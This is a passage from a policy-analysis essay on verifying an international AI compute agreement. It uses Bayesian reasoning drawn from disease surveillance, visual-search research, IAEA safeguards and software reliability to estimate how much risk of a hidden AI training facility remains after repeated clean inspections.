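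Rented chips are a bigger gap. The accounts list them under the cloud company that owns them, even if the user is in another country. Chinese companies can generally rent restricted chips in Southeast Asia legally, and Grunewald thinks that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. A developer could therefore break a limit using chips whose owner and location are both known. Inspectors would find no hidden facility and auditors would find no missing chips, so only checks on what the chips are doing would catch the violation.

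The gap may also grow. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that the world's AI computing power grew 2.6-fold in a year. If a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents grew at that rate, a 5% gap would grow from one million H100-equivalents to 2.6 million in a year. An agreement that tracked every new chip from the factory would prevent this, and Koopmanschap and Barten argue that inspectors would then need to search only for chips that were missing when the agreement began. They consider such tracking feasible and think nobody could currently run a secret factory for advanced chips. But they expect better algorithms to reduce the computation that dangerous capabilities require. A developer could then do more with the same number of missing chips.

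## Why a long clean record can lose its value

A clean result describes a country on the day of the inspection. While factories keep producing chips and the accounts have gaps, a state that had no hidden facility last year may have one now. The calculations so far leave this out because they assume that any hidden facility existed from the start. A real inspection regime would also run for years. Even if the evader does nothing clever in that time, the evidence gets old, the searchers get used to finding nothing, and instruments can stop working without anyone noticing.

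### Old results go out of date

Veterinary services face the same problem when they have to show trading partners that a country is free of a disease. Years of negative tests are some evidence of that, but an infected animal may have crossed the border since the last test. Martin, Cameron and Greiner (2007), in *Demonstrating freedom from disease using multiple complex data sources*, set out a method for valuing old surveillance results, and several later studies have reused the method.

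The method alternates between two steps. Let p be the probability of a hidden facility just before an inspection and q the probability just after a clean result. Let r be the chance that a state without a facility starts one before the next inspection. Then

after a clean inspection: q = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

before the next inspection: p = q + r(1 − q)

The first line is Bayes' rule again, written in probabilities instead of odds. The second line adds the chance that a facility has appeared since the inspectors left.

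Suppose r is 2% a year and inspectors come once a year. The first clean result lowers the probability from 10% to 5.3%, as before. Over the following year the probability rises to 7.2%, so the second clean result lowers it only to 3.7%, compared with 2.7% under the benchmark.

| Yearly clean inspections | Benchmark | With r = 2%, just after the latest inspection | With r = 2%, just before the next one |
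|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 5.3% | 7.2% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 3.7% | 5.6% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 4.8% |
| 5 | 0.35% | 2.3% | 4.2% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 20 | 0.00001% | 2.0% | 4.0% |

The probability levels off once each clean inspection lowers it by as much as the preceding year raised it. It is then r/d, here 4%, just before an inspection and about 2% just after a clean result. Roughly half of that 2% comes from facilities begun in the past year and a quarter from those begun the year before. Results more than a few years old therefore add little, so forty clean years provide almost no more assurance than ten.

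If the inspections stop, the probability rises by nearly two percentage points a year. After five years it is 11.5%, which is higher than before the first inspection. For this reason, some of the suspicion of Iraq that built up while inspectors were away from late 1998 to late 2002 was reasonable.

Australian health authorities look for polio by testing children who suddenly develop limp paralysis from any cause, but most people who catch polio have no symptoms and at most about 2% develop paralysis. *An evaluation of the sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance* (Watkins, Martin and colleagues, 2009) estimated that this system had an 8.2% chance per month of detecting the virus if one person in 100,000 was infected. Starting from even odds, five years without a case would make it 96.9% likely that the country was free of polio at that level. The probability would be 97.8% after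 ten years without a case, and would still be 97.8% after twenty.

Better surveillance would raise this ceiling. If every Australian state had met the World Health Organization's targets for reporting and testing, the monthly chance of detection would have been 23.8%, and confidence would have levelled off at 99.4% after three years. If only one person in a million had been infected, the existing system would have had a 0.9% chance of detecting the virus each month, and twenty clean years would still have left a 31% chance that it was present. Similarly, an inspectorate that is good at finding large facilities could be so poor at finding small ones that years of clean inspections would leave substantial doubt about whether any exist.

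### How often new facilities might start

The 2% is invented, and r is hard to estimate even for diseases. Watkins and colleagues knew of one imported case of polio in 30 years, which gives a chance of 1 in 360 per month if surveillance caught every importation. Counting travelers without symptoms, they thought the true rate of importation might be 100 times higher, but that perhaps one importation in 1,000 would lead to an established infection. A 2026 study of Nigeria, *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination*, assumed a chance of about 1 in 1,000 per month because the virus was by then endemic only in Afghanistan and Pakistan. For hidden AI facilities, there is no known case from which to estimate r.

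Chip tracking would lower r, because a state could then start a new facility only with chips that had already escaped tracking. But r should also cover facilities that grow, since a small cluster may be within the limit at one inspection and over it by the next. *Combining information from surveys of several species*, which applies the method to a tapeworm in Sweden, Finland and mainland Norway, likewise counts an infection as new if it spreads from a low level past the level that the surveys are designed to detect.

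More frequent inspections reduce the effect of ageing, while a longer record does not. With two inspections a year, each as good as the yearly one, the probability would settle between 1.0% and 2.0% instead of between 2.0% and 4.0%. Raising d to 90% while keeping yearly inspections would lower it to 0.2% just after an inspection, but it would rise to 2.2% by the next one, because even a perfect inspection cannot detect what happens in the months after it. A developer with enough chips could complete a hundred-day training run between yearly inspections.

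A clean record loses more of its value with age if some facilities are in a blind spot that all the inspections share. Suppose that a tenth of old facilities and a tenth of new ones are impossible to find. Inspectors never remove these, so they accumulate. The probability of a hidden facility falls to 3.9% after the fourth yearly inspection, then rises to 5.0% after the tenth and 7.6% after the twentieth. A state with twenty clean years would then deserve more suspicion than a state with one. The calculation assumes that a hidden facility lasts forever, but chips wear out and builders may lose interest, so a real increase would probably be slower.

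### Searchers who never find anything

So far d has stayed the same from year to year, but it may change if the inspections depend on people's attention. Watkins and colleagues list the long absence of polio among the reasons Australian doctors under-reported cases of paralysis. Between 2000 and 2005, doctors collected adequate samples from 29% of the reported cases, against a target of 80%.

Psychologists have studied a narrower version of this problem in the laboratory. In the best-known experiment, *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), volunteers looked for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. The targets were no harder to see when they were rare, but the volunteers missed more of them. They missed 7% when half of the images contained a target and 30% when only one in a hundred did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback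 reduce the low prevalence effect*, a 2025 paper on possible remedies.

Experts doing their ordinary work also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 hospital radiologists over nine months. Even then, only about 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a single session, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers.

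The comparison isn't perfect, because the second session took place in a laboratory and the radiologists knew they were in a study. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the difference, since if anything the radiologists should have tried harder when they thought the patients were real. That seems plausible, although knowing that someone is scoring the answers is also a reason to try hard.

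Most of the evidence suggests that when targets are rare, people become more reluctant to report them, not worse at telling them from other things. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift in the threshold for reporting a target but no significant change in the ability to distinguish one. Professionals did not differ significantly from novices. However, smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which may indicate publication bias, and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute more of the misses to lapses of attention.

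The effect does not appear in every experiment. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* (2013) found that even novices were no more likely to miss rare targets than common ones, perhaps because the task was easy.

The remedies have been disappointing. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven in 2007, including slower responses and searching in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, detection improved only with short bursts in which targets were common and searchers learned whether they had been right. These bursts also raised false alarms. Telling searchers that they have missed targets when they haven't can help too, but an inspectorate could hardly deceive its own analysts for years. Planting test targets is another possible remedy, but *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that it did not improve detection over having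 two people screen each image.

*Errors in visual search* (2024) found that people miss clearly visible targets almost at random, so a second look has a fresh chance of finding them, but that they tend to miss faint targets repeatedly. For inspections, this means that conditional independence nearly holds for obvious facilities and fails for ones that are hard to see.

### What carries over to inspections

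A professional satellite image analyst works under different conditions from a volunteer who sees a new picture every few seconds. The analyst may spend hours on one site, consult power records and ask a colleague. But the analyst may also go an entire career without seeing a real hidden facility, a target rarer than any in these experiments.

Analysts also differ from searchers in laboratory studies in the feedback they get. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was larger when searchers learned after every trial whether they had been right, and they suggest that laboratory studies may therefore overstate the problem for real searches. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people do the opposite and accept more doubtful cases as the real ones become rarer. Analysts learn that each site they flagged was innocent, but nobody tells them about a facility they missed. It is hard to say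 which way this would push them, although years of fruitless follow-up visits would probably make most people slower to ask for another.

Much depends on how far detection falls. If it fell in the same proportion as it did for the radiologists, from 88% to 70%, a d of 50% would become about 40%. Ten clean results would then lower the 10% suspicion to 0.07% instead of 0.01%. This weakens the assurance, but much less than a 10% blind share does.

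Extremely rare targets could be a more serious problem. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The same proportional fall would reduce d from 50% to about 15%, and ten clean results would then leave a probability of about 2%.

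Either way, an exercise in which half the sites contain a facility will probably overstate how well the same analysts do in ordinary work. Inspectorates that take d from such exercises will draw too much assurance from every later clean result.

An image classifier with a fixed threshold treats the millionth building exactly as it treated the first, and it spares people the tedium of looking at empty images. But a person still has to judge the images it flags. Suppose it scans 100,000 buildings and flags 1,000 of them, at most one of which is a hidden facility. The person checking those images is looking for a target that appears at most 0.1% of the time, in the range where the players did worst. That person, or a manager with a limited budget for site visits, will also be tempted to raise the threshold so that the software flags fewer buildings.

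### Inspectorates that relax after good results

Institutions can also reduce their effort, even deliberately, after a run of clean results. The IAEA's practice is the clearest example. If a state has accepted both ordinary inspections of its nuclear material and the wider access of the Additional Protocol, the agency can draw its "broader conclusion" that all of the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. According to a paper published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), this requires high confidence that the state's declarations are complete as well as correct. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the agency drew the conclusion for 75 of the 137 eligible states for 2024.

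A state with the broader conclusion can move to "integrated safeguards", under which the agency plans its work for the state as a whole and usually spends fewer days on routine inspections. This is partly to save money, since the agency has more facilities and agreements to cover each year, and inspectors who aren't needed at a well-understood reactor can work elsewhere. There is also a technical reason, which is that a state that diverted spent reactor fuel would still need a plant to extract the plutonium. If the agency is confident that no secret plant exists, frequent checks on the spent fuel become less urgent.

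This is more sensible than just rewarding good behavior. The agency mainly cuts visits to declared sites, and it keeps looking for undeclared activity. It also reconsiders the conclusion every year and can withdraw it. In its report for 2019, the IAEA (2020) could not repeat the conclusion for one state that had received it before.

An AI inspectorate that copied the idea would need to choose carefully which inspections to cut. If it searched for hidden facilities every second year instead of every year, the probability in the ageing example would settle between 4.1% and 7.9%, about twice as high as before. The less frequent searches would give the same assurance as before if the state's r were 1% instead of 2%, since half as many new facilities would need half as many searches.

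But a clean record is very weak evidence that r is low. Once the probability has settled, each yearly inspection has a chance r of finding something. The chance of ten clean years is then about 82% if r is 2% and 90% if r is 1%, so a clean record is little help in telling the two apart. A good case for fewer searches would have to rest on something else, such as full tracking of new chips or unusually wide access for inspectors. The IAEA follows roughly this logic when it requires states to accept the Additional Protocol before it reduces inspections.

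### When silence is suspicious

Most instruments occasionally raise false alarms, so an instrument that never does may have stopped working.

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) showed how evidence that all points the same way can become less convincing as it accumulates. Its example is a Roman pot, dug up in Britain, that is equally likely to have been made in Britain or Italy. British clay contains a trace element, and a laboratory test for it is wrong 30% of the time. But 1% of pots come from workshops that added the element during production. Half of these pots are British and half Italian, and each test on one of them has a 90% chance of being positive.

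The first few positive results make a British origin more likely, and after five the probability is about 95%. However, an ordinary British pot should test negative three times in ten, so a long unbroken run of positive results is much more likely with a contaminated pot, which could have come from either country. After twenty, the probability of a British origin has fallen to 62%, and further positive results bring it closer to 50%.

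Gunn and colleagues apply the same reasoning to witnesses who pick a suspect out of a police line-up. If there is a 1% chance that the line-up is biased against the suspect, confidence in the suspect's guilt starts to fall after three unanimous witnesses and never reaches 95%. Gunn and colleagues also mention an ancient Jewish rule that seems to anticipate this result, under which a court of 23 judges had to acquit a defendant whom all of them found guilty.

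For inspections, the equivalent of a contaminated pot is a dead instrument. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the instrument is dead and therefore always silent, whether or not there is a facility. If it works, it raises a false alarm in 5% of inspections of an innocent country, and it stays silent half the time if a facility exists. The probability of n silent inspections in a row is then

if a facility exists: 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5^n

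if none exists: 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95^n

The likelihood ratio is the first line divided by the second.

| Silent inspections | Chance that the instrument is dead | Probability of a hidden facility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 10% |
| 1 | 5.5% | 5.8% |
| 3 | 6.3% | 2.1% |
| 8 | 8.1% | 0.9% |
| 20 | 14% | 1.4% |
| 40 | 31% | 3.1% |
| 60 | 56% | 5.6% |
| 100 | 91% | 9.1% |

Over the first eight inspections, the absence of alarms is mainly evidence against a facility, because a working instrument would probably have detected one. After that, further inspections without an alarm add little evidence against a facility and mainly suggest that the instrument is dead. A working instrument should raise about three false alarms in 60 inspections of an innocent country, and the chance that it raises none is under 5%. After 60 inspections without an alarm, the chance that the instrument is dead is 56%. If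 it is dead, the inspections have provided no information and the probability of a facility is still 10%. If it works, that probability is practically zero. The overall probability of a facility is therefore about 5.6%.

The reversal happens only because a working instrument sometimes raises false alarms. If it never did, an innocent country would always have a clean record, and the probability would level off at 0.55%, as it did with a 5% chance that the estimate of d was wrong. Gunn and colleagues give a similar example. A standard computer test for prime numbers always accepts a prime and rejects any other number at least three times in four. Repeating the test should make a mistake almost impossible, unless a memory error makes the computer accept everything. Because that could happen, the risk of a mistake levels off at the chance of such an error, however often the test runs. The risk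 doesn't rise again, because a working test also accepts a prime every time.

In the table, the probability never climbs back above the initial 10%, because a dead instrument is assumed to be equally likely in guilty and innocent countries. That assumption may be too generous. If a state with a hidden facility were twice as likely to have a dead instrument, perhaps because it had cut the cable, a very long silence would push the probability towards 18%. Silence might therefore count against a state that could have disabled the instrument, although a shared blind spot alone can never make a clean record count against a state.

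### Alarms that inspectors raise and then clear

A clean record is more reassuring if it includes some false alarms. Suppose that the eighth inspection in the example flags a building, and investigators visit and find a cold store. The inspection still counts as clean, but a dead instrument could not have raised the alarm. If the instrument was either dead from the start or working throughout, the alarm rules out that it was dead, and the probability of a hidden facility drops below 0.1% instead of stopping at 0.9%. Sixty clean inspections with three cleared alarms are therefore much more reassuring than sixty with none, although a government might find the record without alarms easier to present to its public.

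Polio surveillance systems are expected to report a minimum rate of false alarms. Limp paralysis has causes other than polio, so a working system should keep finding cases that turn out not to be polio. The World Health Organization expects at least one such case a year for every 100,000 children under 15, and a country that reports fewer has reason to doubt its surveillance. Australia as a whole came close to this rate between 2000 and 2005, but Victoria reported about half of it and Western Australia even less. An AI inspectorate could set a similar minimum. Smelters, cryptocurrency mines and cold stores also use a lot of electricity, so in a country that has them, a search of electricity records that never flags anything is probably not working.

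Cleared alarms have limits as evidence. An instrument that worked last year may have failed since, so inspectors need recent alarms to show that it still works. The alarms must also have been cleared correctly. American interpreters dismissed a tip about Iraq's plant at Tarmiya, which in a record of inspections would have looked like a false alarm properly resolved. And an alarm over a cold store shows only that the instrument can detect a cold store. It is little evidence of whether the instrument would detect a data center whose builder had buried the power line.

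Gunn and colleagues point out that their model is simple because it treats each test as either sound or completely uninformative. If a failing instrument can still detect something, the probability would fall, then rise as evidence of the fault built up, and eventually fall again because of the instrument's remaining sensitivity, though this last fall could take a very large number of inspections.

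A fall in the number of alarms may also be a sign that searchers have become too cautious. People who grow reluctant to report a rare target usually raise fewer false alarms and miss more real targets. The radiologists wrongly flagged 20% of the healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, which is the expected direction, but the difference was not statistically significant. If an inspectorate's analysts flag fewer sites every year while the country's buildings stay much the same, d has probably fallen, and the latest clean results deserve less weight than the early ones.

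## How much probability of a hidden facility can remain

Blind spots, builders who adapt and ageing results each leave the probability of a hidden facility above the benchmark, but by very different amounts.

### Ten clean results under five assumptions

The table keeps the prior at 10% and the number of clean results at ten, and changes only what the analyst believes about the inspections or the builders.

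| What the analyst assumes | Probability after ten clean results | If clean results continue indefinitely |
|---|---|---|
| Independent inspections, d = 50% | 0.01% | Falls quickly towards zero |
| d unknown, every value from 0 to 100% equally likely | 1.0% | Falls slowly towards zero |
| Blind share of 10% | 1.1% | Stays at 1.1% |
| Blind share of 60%, because builders know the inspections | 6.3% | Stays at 6.3% |
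| Independent yearly inspections, d = 50%, with a 2% chance each year that a new facility starts | 2.0% | Stays at 2.0%, rising to 4.0% before each inspection |

After ten clean results, the highest figure is nearly 600 times the lowest. Ten clean results have a probability of 90% to 96% under the first four assumptions and about 77% under the last, so they provide little evidence about which assumption is right.

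If d is unknown, ten more clean results would lower the probability from 1.0% to about 0.5%, which might justify the expense, but with a blind share of 10% they would leave it at 1.1%. The effects can also occur together. As the ageing example showed, a 10% blind share combined with new facilities at 2% a year leaves a probability of 5.0% after ten yearly inspections, and it rises after that.

A government's initial suspicion matters just as much.

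| Prior | Independent inspections | d unknown | b = 10% | b = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.001% | 0.09% | 0.10% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 0.01% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 6.3% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 8.3% | 9.2% | 38% |

If the inspections are independent, ten clean results lower even a government's initial 50% estimate of the probability of a hidden facility to 0.1%. That government would still be more suspicious than one that began at 1%, but the difference would probably no longer affect policy. With a blind share of 10%, the same two governments end at 9.2% and 0.1%. The first is then almost as suspicious as a government that began at 10% and has seen no inspections. Further clean results can't bring the original two much closer, because their estimates never fall below about 9% and 0.1% respectively.

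If a rival has a 2% chance of starting a hidden facility each year, the probability that one exists after ten clean yearly inspections is about 2%, whether the government's initial estimate was 1%, 10% or 50%. Most of that remaining probability comes from facilities started in recent years. In practice, a government that is more suspicious of its rival will probably also expect it to start new facilities more often.

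### What one would have to believe to get below 0.1%

A government can also choose the probability it wants to reach and calculate how small the blind share, b, has to be. Lowering the probability of a hidden facility from 10% to 0.1% means cutting the odds from 1:9 to 1:999, a factor of 111. Clean results can never cut the odds by more than a factor of 1/b, so b has to be below 1/111, or about 0.9%, even with unlimited inspections. With only ten, b has to be below 0.8%, because inspectors can still miss, by chance, a facility they are able to find.

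| Prior | Largest b that allows a result below 1% | Below 0.1% | Below 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Any | 9.9% | 0.99% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 0.90% | 0.09% |
| 50% | 1.0% | 0.10% | 0.01% |

The 0.9% allowance has to cover everything that could make all the inspections fail together, including disused mines, designs that nobody has thought of, and the possibility that the estimate of d is wrong. A 5% chance of such an error, the figure used earlier, would be more than five times the allowance. Even with no blind spots, yearly inspections with d at 50% can keep the probability of a hidden facility below 0.1% only if the chance that the rival starts one in a given year is also below about 0.1%.

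Evidence that b is this small would be very hard to collect. An inspectorate could ask a friendly government to hide test facilities and count how many the inspectors eventually found. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.9% were impossible to find, it would need about 330 test facilities and would have to find every one. If it missed one, it would need more than 500. The test facilities would also have to resemble those a determined evader would build, and nobody knows what those would look like.

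*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) lists more than 500 AI supercomputers found in public data and estimates that they make up only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. An inspectorate with satellites and intelligence reports would miss much less, so the other 80% to 90% is not an estimate of b. But many of the missing machines probably belonged to owners who had made no special effort to hide them, and deliberately hidden machines would be harder to find. Documented cases of chip smuggling, which people do try to hide, cover less than half of Epoch AI's middle estimate of the total.

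Nearly complete chip accounts could justify a small b for very large facilities. No comparable argument is available for small ones, so claiming that their b is below 0.9% would be little more than a guess.

### Starting from beliefs one can defend

Nobody has measured b for hidden AI facilities, so it is fair to object that any single figure in the tables rests on invented inputs, and 1.1% may seem no better founded than 0.01%. The benchmark depends just as much on an invented input, since it sets b to zero. The required values of b follow from the arithmetic, whatever the true value is.

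Engineers who assess safety-critical software have the same difficulty, because they must estimate how often a program will fail after seeing it fail rarely or never. In the early 1990s, Britain was licensing the Sizewell B nuclear reactor, which relied partly on software to shut it down in an emergency. The software was originally required to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. Regulators eventually accepted one in 1,000, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a backup. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes the reasoning as roughly that an expert who is fairly confident of one in 10,000 can safely claim one in 1,000, and examines when such reasoning is valid.

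Their answer became known as conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a complete prior, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate, which no expert can honestly supply. The conservative method requires only beliefs the expert can defend. From all the priors consistent with those beliefs, it uses the one that gives the worst result.

In the simplest case, the expert states one belief, that the failure probability is below y, and admits a doubt x that this is wrong. The worst prior consistent with this puts the software exactly at y if the expert is right, and makes it fail every time if the expert is wrong. The probability of failure on the next demand is then

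x × 1 + (1 − x) × y = x + y − xy

An expert who believes the probability of failure is one in 10,000 would need 99.91% confidence in that belief to claim a probability of one in 1,000. The claim must include all of the expert's doubt, so an expert with a 1% doubt can never claim a probability of failure below about 1%, however low they believe it to be.

The method gives less pessimistic estimates once the software has run without failing. Bishop and colleagues take an expert who is 99% confident that the software fails on fewer than one demand in 2,000. Before any tests, the worst-case probability of failure per demand is 1.05%. It falls to 0.057% after 50 demands without a failure and to 0.0504% after 1,000. It never falls below 0.05%, the level the expert named, unless the expert also allows that the software might be perfect.

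Those calculations assume that the tests are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, dropped that assumption. They considered assessors who see a 5% chance that each success makes the next more likely, perhaps because the tests are too easy or because the program that checks the answers misses failures. As successful tests accumulate, an assessor's worst-case confidence that the software is good enough rises to a peak, then falls towards zero. Even good software should eventually fail if it has any faults, so a very long run of successes starts to look like a problem with the tests.

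The result changes if the software might have no faults at all. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), the same two researchers show that confidence then levels off instead of falling. Let θ be the prior probability that the software is perfect and φ the probability that the tests are positively correlated. For a demanding reliability target, the worst-case confidence approaches

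θ / (θ + φ)

An assessor with θ at 70% and φ at 5% could therefore never become more than about 93% confident, however many tests the software passed.

This version applies to inspections because a country without a hidden facility can pass every inspection. In the running example, the probability that there is no facility is 90%, and the probability that there is one in the blind spot is 10% of 10%, or 1%. The formula gives 0.90/(0.90 + 0.01), or 98.9%. The remaining 1.1% matches the earlier figure, so two fields have reached the same limit by different methods.

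### The worst case for the standing example

A state that can justify only a partial belief about d can use the same method to work out how much it can conclude from ten clean results. Each row of the next table keeps the 10% prior and uses the least favorable set of facilities consistent with that row's belief.

| What the state can defend | Worst case after 1 clean result | After 10 | After 20 |
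|---|---|---|---|
| Each inspection has a 50% chance of finding any facility | 5.3% | 0.01% | 0.00001% |
| The average is 50%, and no facility has less than a 20% chance | 5.3% | 0.74% | 0.08% |
| The chance is at least 50% for nine facilities in ten | 5.8% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| The average chance is 50% | 5.3% | 5.3% | 5.3% |

A state that can justify only an average detection rate cannot count on repeated inspections to add assurance. An average of 50% could mean that inspectors find half of all facilities on the first inspection and never find the others, in which case the next nine inspections add nothing. Tests that report a single success rate therefore give much less reason to rely on a long series of inspections than they seem to.

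A minimum chance of detection is far more useful if it holds for every facility than if it holds for only nine in ten. When it holds for every facility, clean results keep reducing the probability of a hidden one, even if the minimum is only 20% per inspection, though it then takes twenty inspections to get below 0.1%. When it holds for only nine in ten, the figures are the same as for a blind share of 10%. An analyst can therefore use b = 10% without believing that a tenth of facilities are impossible to find, simply because they have no defensible argument about that tenth.

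The method has weaknesses. Bishop and colleagues concede that its results are too pessimistic to be useful without operating evidence, and they note that experts are poor at judging very small probabilities. The analyst must also defend the 10% prior. An engineer who is too pessimistic about a program may delay a reactor, but a government that is too pessimistic about a rival may accuse an innocent state. The worst case is best understood as the most suspicion the evidence permits, and a government's best estimate will usually be lower.

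Researchers continue to develop the method. Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derives the worst-case probability that software will keep working without failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a version for self-driving cars, in which developers deploy the cars in stages and use each stage's safe driving to tighten the conservative prediction for the next. However, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, caution that even a thorough and costly safety assessment may be wrong, citing the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant.

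### The answer depends on size

At Sizewell B, regulators settled for a weaker claim that they could support. An inspectorate can do the same by claiming only that there is no hidden facility above a certain size. A builder can hide 1,000 chips in many more ways than 300,000, so b should be smaller for a larger facility.

If b were 50% for a facility of 1,000 H100-equivalents and 0.5% for one of 300,000, and the prior were 10% for each, ten clean results would leave a 5.3% probability that the small facility exists and a 0.07% probability that the large one does. An inspectorate could report both figures without contradiction, so the statement "the probability of a hidden facility is 1%" would be almost meaningless unless it gave a size.

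The prior probability of a hidden facility should also depend on the facility's size, though whether it should rise or fall with size is not obvious. A small facility is cheaper and easier to hide, so more states could build one, but they would gain less from it. A useful report would therefore give a separate probability for each of several sizes, with the sizes updated as better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips.

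### An estimate of how much a state could divert

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how many chips China could divert to a secret project before an AI deal with the United States takes effect. The estimate appears in "Covert AI Projects," a supplement to *AI 2040*, a scenario by Thomas Larsen and five co-authors that the group published in July 2026. The scenario follows the group's recommended policy, Plan A, in which the two countries reach the deal in 2029, AI research becomes public, and governments delay superintelligence until 2040.

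The supplement assumes that China plans the diversion competently and begins a year before the deal, and that the United States carries out Plan A's policies competently. Under those assumptions, China could acquire 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power by the start of the deal without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The forecasters see a one-in-five chance that the true figure lies outside this range.

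In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. The interval then runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million, and in the branch of the story that follows a Chinese covert project, the project has about 500,000. Epoch AI's middle estimate of past smuggling, 660,000, already falls within that range and would be 0.33% of the 2029 stock.

The interval describes what a state could divert if it tried, so it doesn't help set the prior probability that a hidden facility exists. It does suggest that chip accounts alone could miss large diversions. A hundred-day run at the highest proposed ceiling, 10^27 FLOP, would need nearly 300,000 H100s. That is 0.15% of the stock, close to the bottom of the interval. If the estimate is right, a state that tried would probably get enough chips to exceed even the most permissive limit.

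"Unambiguous" is a demanding standard, though. The United States might have evidence of missing shipments and an informant's story without being able to prove anything. A search that found such evidence would not be clean in the sense used here, and the United States should raise its estimate of the probability of a hidden facility even if it could not justify a public accusation.

The interval also stops at the start of the deal, so it leaves out the chance that somebody exposes the project later. The forecasters think later exposure is very likely even without new technology, although they are less sure of this. In their scenario, governments are very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists, because they have reliable lie detectors and ways to check what AI systems are doing without revealing secrets. If "very likely" meant 90% over the life of the deal, the equivalent blind share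 would be 10%, which leaves a 1.1% probability of a hidden facility in the standing example. Getting below 0.1% would require more than 99% confidence in later detection. Much of the assurance in the scenario therefore depends on technology that does not yet work well enough.

Larsen (2026) writes in *Plan A*, a post listing questions for further work, that many of the forecasters on the team had different intuitions about covert projects and that they "continue to have substantial uncertainty". He thinks more work could improve the analysis considerably, and asks whether governments or companies could act soon to make covert projects much less viable.

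Larsen also estimates how much a shortage of chips would slow a secret project. He expects the period of very rapid AI progress to take about six times as long with a tenth of the computing power, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. If the same ratio held for each further factor of ten, a project with a hundredth of the computing power would take 36 times as long. A project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would have less than a hundredth of the computing power that the scenario's open projects use for research. But because Plan A makes research public, the secret project could copy the open projects' algorithms, which would make up part of the lost time.

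### How much remaining risk is tolerable

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about how many inspections a ban on all nuclear tests would require. Seismometers could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have needed to visit suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three visits a year, and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not the results of technical calculations. The treaty the two governments signed later that year did not ban underground tests, which were the ones that required intrusive inspections.

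The standing example shows how much such a dispute can depend on the unstated assumption that inspections are independent. If they are, three clean results would leave a 1.4% probability of a hidden facility and seven would leave 0.09%, a sixteenfold difference that might be worth a hard negotiation. With a blind share of 10%, they would leave 2.3% and 1.2%. Inspections in 1963 would have followed up particular tremors, so these figures don't apply to the test ban itself. But two governments negotiating an AI agreement could spend their effort on the number of inspections when the blind share matters more.

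A crude way to decide whether 1.2% is acceptable is to compare the harm a hidden facility would do with the good the agreement does. At 1.1%, the agreement is worth keeping unless a hidden facility would do more than about 90 times as much harm as the agreement does good. At 0.01%, the ratio would have to exceed 9,000. A government that puts the ratio at ten can accept either probability, and one that puts it at a million should reject both. The question of independence affects the decision only for governments that put the ratio between about 90 and 9,000.

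Experience with nuclear weapons has made some specialists wary of very high ratios. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Ankit Panda and James McKeon (2026) advise people who work on AI verification against planning around the worst case. They observe that the greater a technology's consequences, the harder it is for governments to stop worrying about worst cases. American planners, for example, never stopped fearing a Soviet first strike. The corresponding fears about AI are that a superintelligence gets out of control or that a rival crosses some key threshold first.

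If a government rejects an agreement because it leaves a 1.1% or even a 6% chance of a hidden facility, the usual result is no agreement, and the rival can train openly with all of its chips. A government that demands near certainty may therefore end up with a much larger risk than the one it refused. This is roughly what happened with underground nuclear testing, which continued legally after 1963.

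Others think that even a small hidden project could be decisive. Daley, who takes this possibility seriously, notes that some nuclear agreements rested on each side accepting that the other could destroy it, whereas a large enough lead in AI might give one side a lasting monopoly. If so, a state that honors an agreement while its rival cheats could lose far more than it would have lost in an open race, because it has given up the chance to keep pace. An agreement then looks much less favorable compared with having none, and a 1% remaining probability of a hidden facility may be too high.

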